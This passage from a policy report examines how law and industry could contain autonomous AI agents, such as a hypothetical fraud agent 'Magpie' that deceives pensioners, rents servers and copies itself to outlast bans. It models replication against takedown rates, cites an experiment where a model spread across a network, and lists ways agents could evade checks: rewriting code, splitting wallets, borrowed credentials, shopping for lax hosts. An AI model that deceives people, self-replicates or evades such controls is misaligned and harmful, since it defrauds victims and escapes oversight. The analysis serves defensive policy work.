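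The Canadian government's proposed *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), introduced in June as Bill C-34, would cover large social networks and major chatbots, but it does not appear to cover a company that only rents a server to an agent. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, covered companies would have to describe any protocols they have for escalating serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so. The bill would not impose a simple duty to call the police, though GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, explains that a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact them. The B.C. government (2026) wants clear, enforceable expectations about reporting credible threats. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, the Canadian media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) expected a parliamentary committee to consider changes in the new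 year.

### A therapist's duty to protect

The duty that OpenAI denies having comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he would kill a woman, unnamed but easy to identify, when she returned from Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

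California's Supreme Court held that if a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. A warning is only one way to meet the duty, although the case is often called the source of a "duty to warn".

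Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn local families because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A California statute now generally limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

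Even if courts applied these limits to providers, most agents with stated harmful aims would fall outside the duty. Magpie threatens people's savings, and its registry entry names no one. ChaosGPT declared a violent aim, but its target, humanity, is a much larger group than the families in *Thompson*. The duty would cover an agent that asked an API vendor for help finding and poisoning a particular person.

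### Whether providers should have the same duty

The best argument for extending *Tarasoff* is that a provider may be the only one who knows about the danger. An API vendor can receive an agent's entire plan while the intended victim has never heard of the agent. Giving a warning is a small burden when a life is at stake, and OpenAI already has reviewers who decide which accounts to refer. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota, proposes a mandatory reporting law under which experts would screen the content first. It accepts that this may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where no credible threat of imminent harm is clearly visible.

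But a therapist is trained to assess patients and usually meets them in person. Diab argues that AI providers lack the context to tell when a threat is real. The same words can come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone planning an attack. The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) quotes Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, who says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

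Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its reviewers report 90 of them, along with one in every 10,000 harmless users. The police would receive 90 useful reports and about 10,000 false ones. If each visit took four hours of police time, finding one real attacker would take about 450 hours, or roughly $22,000 at $50 an hour. Most people would probably accept that for a chance to prevent a massacre, but it would be too much for a chance to prevent a $9,000 fraud. The calculation leaves out the harm to the roughly 10,000 innocent people the police would visit.

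Penalties can make over-reporting worse. A bank may be fined for failing to report a suspicious payment but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent one. American financial firms now file more than four million reports a year. If courts held API vendors liable for staying silent but not for reporting too much, vendors would have a similar incentive to over-report.

Privacy is the other main objection. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that such proposals could put people's private conversations with AI under state surveillance, and prefers narrow safeguards based on warrants. People might also stop asking for help if they fear being reported. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made this argument about therapy, and it seems at least as strong for chatbots, because users can switch to another model in a minute or run one at home.

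These objections are weaker when the customer is an ownerless agent, which cannot be frightened by a police visit. They still apply, because Magpie's prompts contain details of pensioners' finances, and an honest agent may be working through its owner's private email. The more practical difficulty is that the police cannot visit an agent. They could find a person in Tumbler Ridge from her name and address, but a report about Magpie might give them only a wallet, so the companies that supply Magpie may be better placed to act in the short term.

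### Why one ban may not be enough

Van Rootselaar returned with a second account. An agent that can rent servers and copy itself to them could return many times, and could already be running elsewhere when a host bans it. It persists as long as new copies start faster than providers remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

Suppose each copy starts 0.2 new copies a day, or one every five days on average, and providers remove a tenth of the copies each day. If the rates stay constant, an agent with N₀ copies will have this number after t days:

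N(t) = N₀ × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

The difference between the rates is 0.1, so the number of copies doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or about 7 days. If providers start sharing notices, then when one host finds a copy, the others look for the same agent. If this raises the removal rate to 0.3, the difference becomes −0.1, and the number of copies halves in about 7 days.

| | Each provider acts alone | Providers share notices |
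|---|---|---|
| New copies per existing copy per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Removals per existing copy per day | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average life of a copy | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| New copies it starts in that time | 2 | 0.67 |
| 100 copies become, after 28 days | About 1,640 | About 6 |

A single ban has much less effect. If ten of the 100 copies are on one host and the host removes them all, the other 90 will replace them in about a day.

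These rates are invented, and a real agent would face other limits, such as the cost of running each copy. An agent that earned little could not keep doubling. However, copies could survive with sellers that ignored notices, and Qu and colleagues expect control by cloud companies to make such agents rarer but not eliminate them.

Shared notices also help only if other hosts can recognise the copies. A wallet address is enough if the copies share one wallet, but each can have its own. A better notice might include the text of the agent's website, the wallet that first sent money to all the copies, or a digital fingerprint of the agent's code. An agent could avoid a fingerprint match by rewriting its code, but hiding the source of its money on a public blockchain would be harder.

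### How companies warn one another

Banks have the clearest legal channel. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows financial institutions to share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. They must register with FinCEN, check that the other institution has registered too, and keep the information confidential. The law then protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. They can share the underlying facts, but not a suspicious activity report or whether one exists. An ordinary host or registrar cannot join, because the law does not require it to have an anti-money-laundering programme.

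For hacking, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives a wider range of companies similar protection when they exchange technical signs of an attack. They must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The Act would be much more useful against an agent that broke into computers than against one that lied to pensioners. Companies also cannot rely on it indefinitely, because Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily.

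The technology industry also runs voluntary schemes. Through Lantern, companies exchange signals about accounts involved in child sexual exploitation. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google and two non-profits launched in 2024, collects signs of scams, such as fraudulent web addresses. Beacon Network, which TRM Labs started in 2025, alerts cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers when money from a wallet flagged by investigators reaches them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, have agreed to share information about threats to their models. Together these schemes could cover much of what an agent like Magpie does, but a small host that belongs to none of them may never receive a warning.

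Privacy law limits what a notice can contain. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a company generally cannot share the content of a customer's messages without consent or another exception. It can give other companies records that do not reveal the content, such as a name or the time of a payment, but it needs an exception to give the same records to the government. A host may therefore find it legally easier to warn a competitor about a fraudster than to tell the police. European data protection law requires a valid reason for sharing personal data and restricts the handling of data about criminal offences. A wallet address can be personal data if it leads to a human owner, and a host may not know whether it does.

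Competition law usually allows companies to tell one another about a fraud and then decide separately what to do. But if rival hosts agreed not to serve anyone on a shared blacklist, a rejected customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A company that falsely accuses a customer could also face a defamation claim.

Separate decisions also limit the harm from a mistaken ban. If one host bans an honest shop, the shop can move. If its registrar, payment firms and every other host copy the decision without checking it, the shop may have to close. A notice that includes evidence lets each company check for itself instead of repeating the first company's mistake, as it would if it acted on only a name on a list. The time spent checking lowers the removal rate, but each company can restrict the account while it investigates.

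### A notice about Magpie

Suppose an employee at the API vendor reads Magpie's emails, realises they are part of a fraud and closes Magpie's access. No American law requires the vendor to tell the police or Magpie's other suppliers. The vendor can still send the host, the registrar and Circle the address of the public website, along with Magpie's wallet address and payment times. It should be more careful with the emails, which contain pensioners' private details and may be protected communications.

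The host would not need the emails, because it could look at the website and search the registry. The registrar could do the same before disabling the domain name.

If Magpie had copies on five other hosts and they all shared one wallet, Circle could stop every copy from paying in USDC by blocking that wallet's address. If each copy had its own wallet, Circle would first have to find the wallets by tracing the payments that funded them. In either case, copies that had paid for a month's hosting in advance could keep running until the month ended or their hosts removed them.

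## Proposed duties: agent credentials, registration and counterparty checks

A warning about Magpie can go out only after somebody recognises the fraud. Several researchers want sellers to check each agent before serving it, much as a bank checks a new customer. These know-your-agent (KYA) checks cover who the agent is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Some proposals would make the checks optional, while others would penalise sellers who skip them.

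### Five questions about an agent

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides KYA into five checks, each with its own evidence:

- Identity: who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? The evidence includes a persistent identifier and a record of the operator.
- Capability: what can the agent do? The firm would look at its software version, tools and test results.
- Authority: what may the agent do? This depends on its principal's instructions, the limits on its wallet and the means of revoking its permissions.
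- Provenance: how did a particular action come about? The firm would need the original instruction, the data and tools the agent used, and the payment record.
- Recourse: who can stop the agent or put things right? There should be a responsible human, a way to pause the agent, and a dispute procedure, insurance or a contractual remedy.

Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. An agent may be able to send bank transfers but have permission only to buy weather data.

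Under this scheme, each firm gathers the evidence itself from operators, wallets and registries, and no single body issues a credential. Gong presents KYA as a framework for a firm's own controls, so a firm that skipped a check would be penalized only if some other rule or contract required that check.

Magpie would do badly on these checks. It could offer its wallet address as an identifier, but it has no named operator, no spending limits and no human who has agreed to accept responsibility for it. An honest agent built by an anonymous hobbyist would fail the same checks, so failing them is not evidence of fraud. However, a host that looked for Magpie's operator would probably open Magpie's registry entry and read its stated aim.

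Other registry entries may reveal very little. Gong cites research on registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The research found that many entries were placeholders rather than working agents.

### An identifier for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one running copy with its own user and history. The company that runs the system would issue the ID, and the software would send it with every request to an outside service. The ID could link to safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

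These links would help trace agents that copy themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents with different AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the IDs back to the original agent and then, with a warrant if necessary, to its user.

A seller would need to know that nobody had altered the ID in transit, that the named issuer created it, and that the agent had not copied it from another agent. Existing cryptographic methods can help with all three, but they cannot show whether the issuer is honest or has its facts right.

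Chan and colleagues suggest that governments or sellers require IDs only where an AI system can have a large effect, such as when it makes large payments or contacts people. An agent without an ID could still use many services, perhaps with a limit on its number of requests. Under this approach, the marketplace would have a good reason to ask for Magpie's ID before arranging the $40 errand, because it involves a human worker. The registrar would have less reason to ask before selling a $12 domain name.

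Magpie might not have an ID to show, because its software runs on a rented server and no AI company operates it. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for such agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. That would keep independent developers from being locked out, but a certificate that any program could get automatically would reveal little about who was behind it.

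Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which means verifying a person or company and linking them to an agent, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name secret unless somebody needed it for a legal claim. They also suggest that agents reach a service through separate "agent channels", which a host could close during an attack without cutting off human customers. They expect digital platforms to drive adoption, partly because people may prefer to deal with an agent if somebody is accountable for it.

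### Registered companies and compulsory checks

Arbel and colleagues would give the checks legal force. Agents that took economically significant actions would have to act through one of the AI-run companies described earlier, and businesses would have to verify the company's credentials. A purchase would work like this:

1. The owner registers the company. A public registry records the owner and a public key, which anyone can use to check the company's digital signatures.
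2. The owner gives the matching private key to a managing agent. That agent can issue limited permissions to others, such as permission to spend up to $100.
3. An agent signs its order for a server and presents its permission.
4. The host's software checks the signature and the permission against the registry, which should take well under a second.
5. If the agent causes harm, the victim can sue the company, and a court or investigator can trace its owners.

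The technology for agent credentials and registration is ordinary. Browsers already verify websites' certificates in a similar way, and states already register companies. Getting sellers to check an agent's credentials is harder.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that the market would do this alone. A careful buyer may insist on dealing with a registered agent, but a pensioner who receives an email from a stranger has no such choice. Dishonest agents can lie about their registration. Some sellers want anonymous customers, and others would rather not know who their customers are. The penalties must therefore outweigh the benefits of anonymous trade. Arbel and colleagues list several possible penalties, including joint liability for sellers that fail to check, exclusion of unregistered agents from the financial system, and criminal penalties for using false credentials.

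Under joint liability, a host that sold to Magpie without checking could owe the bus driver his $9,000 even if it had never heard of the fraud. At the earlier rate of one fraud per 1,000 accounts, selling to unregistered agents would cost the host an average of $9 per sale. That is more than the first month's rent on a $5 server, so the host would probably refuse all unregistered agents.

A lighter version would apply only in high-risk areas, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This would spare most small sellers, but it might not cover Magpie's host, which sells only computing, even though Magpie's fraud concerns pensions.

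A registered owner will not always have to pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they put into the company, although courts could make an owner pay more if the owner directed the fraud or gave the company too little money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or control. Magpie's developer intended the fraud and would have little defence. The developer of an agent that turned to fraud after a year of lawful trading might have a much better defence, even with a perfect registration record.

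### Refusing unregistered agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would tie each agent to a legal person and to machine-readable documents defining its authority. Software would check each important action against those documents before the agent could take it. The registry would have to be independent of AI companies, and a government could run it or accredit somebody else to do so. An organisation could refuse to let unregistered agents use its systems without waiting for a new law or for other companies to agree.

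Under the scheme, the registry would not accept an agent whose ownership was unclear. A registered agent might also have to contact its control system regularly, and would lose its authority if it failed to do so or if its credential expired. Suppose Magpie's developer had to renew its credential every 30 days. If the developer abandoned Magpie, the agent could trade for at most another 30 days with sellers that checked credentials. Each copy of an agent would need its own entry beneath its parent's and could not have wider authority than the parent.

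Blycha and colleagues argue that company directors' existing duties of care may come to require tools for checking counterparties once such tools are available and affordable, but they do not propose a separate penalty for a seller that fails to check. A regulator could also make registration a condition of taking part in a regulated activity.

There are reasons for caution about how well the scheme would work. Some of the authors are linked to Nooriam, a company that develops its protocols, and the authors are still running simulations to measure how much harm it would prevent. They also acknowledge that a contract between registered parties may leave an injured stranger, such as the bus driver, dependent on ordinary liability law.

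| Proposal | Who issues or records the credential | What it is meant to prove | Who checks | What follows if a seller does not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong: five checks | No single issuer | Who is responsible, what the agent can and may do, and how to stop it | Firms that use or deal with agents | No new penalty |
| Chan and colleagues: agent IDs | The company running the AI system | Which running copy made a request | Sellers of high-impact services | Depends on whether a government requires the check |
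| Chan and colleagues: identity binding | An identity service or trusted intermediary | That a legal person is linked to the agent | Platforms and others dealing with the agent | No fixed penalty |
| Arbel and colleagues: registered companies | A state or national registry | Which company is buying, and that the agent may act for it | Businesses and platforms | Possibly joint liability for the harm |
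| Blycha and colleagues: registered agents only | An independent registry | Who answers for the agent and what it may do | Organisations that adopt the rule | No separate penalty, but directors may have to justify the decision |

If Magpie's four providers had all followed Arbel and colleagues' rule, Magpie would have needed a registered company before buying its domain name. The developer would have had to give a real name, use a false one or pay somebody else to be the owner. Blycha and colleagues' rule would have had much the same effect, but only at the providers that chose to adopt it.

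### Bonds and insurance

A seller could also require agents, whatever their purpose, to be backed by money that victims can claim. Blycha and colleagues describe a three-tier registration scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. The basic tier gives an agent an identifier. The standard tier records its function and the person responsible for it, in return for some legal protection. The full tier adds a surety bond, which guarantees payment if the agent causes a covered loss.

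A bond can compensate victims even if it is too small to deter fraud. A $10,000 bond would have covered the bus driver's loss. But if a fraudster expects to steal $9,000 and victims manage to claim the bond half the time, the bond would have to exceed $18,000 before the expected loss outweighed the theft. Setting aside $18,000 that could have earned 5% a year would cost an honest developer $900 a year, to run a server that costs $60. A bond therefore makes more sense for an agent that handles other people's savings than for every agent that rents a server.

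The scheme would also need a court, an arbitrator or an insurer to decide who gets the money, because a blockchain program can release a bond automatically but cannot determine whether an email deceived a pensioner. It would have to stop false claimants from using up the bonds of honest agents.

Insurance spreads the cost across many agents, and insurers can charge more for risky ones. But liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose, so an ordinary policy held by Magpie's developer might not pay. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could pay victims even if nobody could find the developer.

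Payments through x402 could not yet support a large fund. A 1% levy on the $25.62 million in payments that TRM Labs counted after removing obvious self-dealing would have raised about $256,000 in 17 months, enough to cover 28 losses the size of the bus driver's. A fund for agents in general would need contributions from other parts of the industry, such as card networks, cloud companies or AI developers.

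### Limits for unidentified agents

A seller can let unidentified agents buy small amounts and ask for more information only when the possible harm grows. Gong describes wallets with spending caps, time limits and lists of approved sellers, which would still apply if the agent behaved badly. These limits protect a principal whose agent makes mistakes, but they do not restrain Magpie, because its developer could choose a wallet without them. To protect the public, sellers or payment firms would have to set the limits.

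Price is a poor guide to where sellers should set their limits. Magpie's domain name, first month of hosting and errand together cost $57, so a $100 monthly cap would not have stopped any of these purchases. A $50 cap would have stopped the errand if the sellers had combined their sales records, but Magpie could have split its purchases between two wallets. Sellers could reduce this problem by treating wallets funded from the same source as one customer, although that would sometimes group strangers who use the same exchange.

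Limits on what an agent can do are more promising. A host could let an unidentified agent run a website but not send bulk email. Amazon's cloud already blocks new servers from sending email through the standard port until the customer asks it to lift the restriction. A marketplace could likewise accept parcel errands only from identified customers. These rules would have slowed Magpie even if nobody had checked its registry entry.

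Hadfield and Koh suggest a related approach, requiring a licence based on particular training for agents that work in areas such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Domain name rules show how a seller could enforce this requirement. The operator of the .bank ending sells names only to verified banks and related organisations. A registry could do the same for a pensions ending, although Magpie could still buy a lookalike name under .com.

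### Watching for servers that buy servers

An agent that copies itself needs somewhere to run the copy. Qu and colleagues note that a self-funded agent depends on hosts and model vendors that accept cryptocurrency, because it cannot easily open a bank account. New server purchases are therefore a practical place to look for self-copying agents.

A host could watch for a sequence in which a program on one rented server orders a second server, the same software starts there within minutes, and the new copy begins paying from its own wallet. No single step is suspicious, since an online shop may add 20 servers automatically before Christmas and companies keep backup copies of their software. But the shop's new servers normally stay on the same account, and the shop can name someone who is responsible for them.

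The host could ask for that person's confirmation before a new copy rented more servers. In the earlier example of a self-copying agent, the number of copies doubled about every seven days. If the rule meant that each copy made 0.05 new copies a day rather than 0.2, and the removal rate stayed the same, the number would halve about every 14 days. The rule would make it harder for Magpie to survive by spreading, but it would not stop the original fraud, which needed only one server.

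A host sees less of the sequence if each copy moves to a competitor. It may notice a program on its server logging in to another host, but it cannot easily see what happens there. To trace the sequence, hosts would have to share information, or a payment firm would have to recognise that one wallet had paid for a server and then funded a new customer's wallet.

### Registered fraudsters and rented credentials

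A credential can show who is responsible for an agent without showing what the agent is for. Magpie's developer could register it as a pensions information service and pass every check until somebody complained. Supporters of registration can accept this limit because registration still helps to trace the person responsible, as a driving licence helps the police find a driver without proving that the driver was sober. Registration would have given the bus driver somebody to sue and might have deterred the developer.

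This reply depends on the registry verifying its records. In the shell-company experiments, many firms that should have asked for identification did not, and agent registries could fail in the same way. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. In one study, websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest companies have more to gain from a certificate, so one that is easy to get may mislead people.

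Even an accurate record may name the wrong person. A fraudster could pay a student $200 to register an agent and then hand over the key. Chan and colleagues say people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation. That risk would worry a company with a valuable name more than a student who never plans to run another agent. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of agents trading their records in a market, so a buyer might acquire a record of several years' good behaviour along with a credential.

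*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, covers "dual-identity" credentials, which bind an agent to its owner and record who authorised it. They make it easier to trace a borrowed credential to the lender. But a seller may struggle to detect the borrowing from unusual behaviour, the way a bank might detect a stolen card from unusual spending, because an agent can respond differently to the same instruction each time.

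*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stricter method. An ordinary key does not prove who operates an agent or what code it runs, so the system would check the operator's biometrics and produce a mathematical proof that the agent was running the registered program. The proof would fail if a fraudster bought the student's key and substituted different software, but every check could still pass if the student had originally registered the fraudulent software.

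### The cost to honest users and small sellers

Registration would also affect people who have good reasons to be anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that it could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and put personal data at risk if somebody broke into the database. Even an ID without a name could let companies track an agent across services, as cookies let them track people across websites. A long record of an agent's purchases may reveal a lot about its owner.

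Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a payment card. A shop learns that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal process requires disclosure. The comparison fits only part of the proposal, which also calls for public records of who owns each company. A registry that held names privately, as Blycha and colleagues prefer, would protect owners better.

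Agents could use a different ID with each seller. Then the host and the registrar could not combine their records to profile a customer, but they also could not easily warn each other about a dishonest one. A trusted intermediary could keep a record of which IDs belong to the same agent and release it after a credible complaint, although the intermediary would become an attractive target for hackers and governments.

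The cost to a small seller comes mainly from setting up the checks. If setup costs $5,000, a company with a million agent orders would pay half a cent per order, while one with 1,000 orders would pay $5 per order, which is all the revenue a cheap server brings in during its first month. Small sellers might stop serving agents, leaving more of the market to large companies. An x402 facilitator could reduce the cost by checking the agent's credential at the same time as its payment signature, but the public would then depend on a few facilitators to do the checks properly.

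Sellers also need to know that the customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues would not require people to show new credentials when they buy things themselves, so Magpie could pretend to be a person. Tests that try to tell people from software are unreliable, and telling an agent from an ordinary script is even harder. A seller could require a credential for every order that arrived through a channel designed for agents, and keep its existing checks for everyone else. To pose as a person, Magpie would then have to pass those checks, which might ask for a card or a telephone number. But it could easily avoid the credential rule if the seller accepted anonymous cryptocurrency from people.

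### Agents that go elsewhere

Refusing unregistered agents may send them to less careful sellers. If nine hosts in ten checked credentials and Magpie tried hosts at random, it would need about ten attempts on average to find one that did not. A person might give up after a few refusals, but software could make ten attempts in under a minute. Partial adoption would therefore do little to stop a persistent agent from renting its first server.

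Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would prefer registered customers because they could enforce contracts against them. This incentive is weak when the customer pays in advance, as with Magpie's $5, because the host doesn't need to sue for payment. Penalties for the seller, or pressure from its own payment firms and internet suppliers, would probably matter more.

Some agents may be able to steal what they need instead of buying it. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available AI model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the result does not show that the model could do the same on a well-protected network. But the agent that Symantec caught was already looking for exposed models and stolen access keys. A credential check would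 not help a victim whose computer an attacker had taken over, and a stolen credential could pass the check until its owner noticed the theft and cancelled the credential.

Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme does not prevent break-ins. They argue that an agent on a stolen computer would still face checks whenever it tried to buy services or sell its work, and that the scheme would become more effective as more organisations joined. These checks are a reasonable defence against fraud, which requires dealing with other people. Magpie, for example, could run on a stolen computer but would still need a convincing domain name and somebody to move the bank card. The checks are a weaker defence against an agent that only damages the machines it has broken into.

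Registration would be most useful for tracing the people responsible for agents that gradually become harmful or break down, because their developers had no reason to hide at the start. It would be less useful against someone who planned a fraud from the beginning. Limits on bulk email, parcel errands and self-copying would apply in both cases, and a host or marketplace could introduce them without waiting for a national registry.

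### Whether pending laws would require these checks

The main frontier AI bills before the US Congress focus on companies that develop powerful models. They do not appear to require hosts, registrars or payment firms to check the credentials of agents they sell to. An API vendor that built its own model could have new duties as a developer under such a law, whether or not it sold to Magpie.

As Blycha and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Most agents probably fall outside those categories. The database also does not record what a particular agent may buy, and these rules don't require hosts to look up their customers in it.

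In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents. It advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what the agents can do and to make people accountable for them. The framework is voluntary and is mainly for these organisations, not for the outside businesses that sell to their agents.

China's general identity rules come closer to what these researchers want. Its Cybersecurity Law, amended with effect from 1 January 2026, requires registrars and internet access providers to obtain customers' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who will not give them. A Chinese registrar could not lawfully have sold Magpie its domain name knowing only a wallet address. The rule was not designed for agents and does not address their aims or authority. Such a duty can also do harm, because the records that identify a fraudster can identify a government's critics too.
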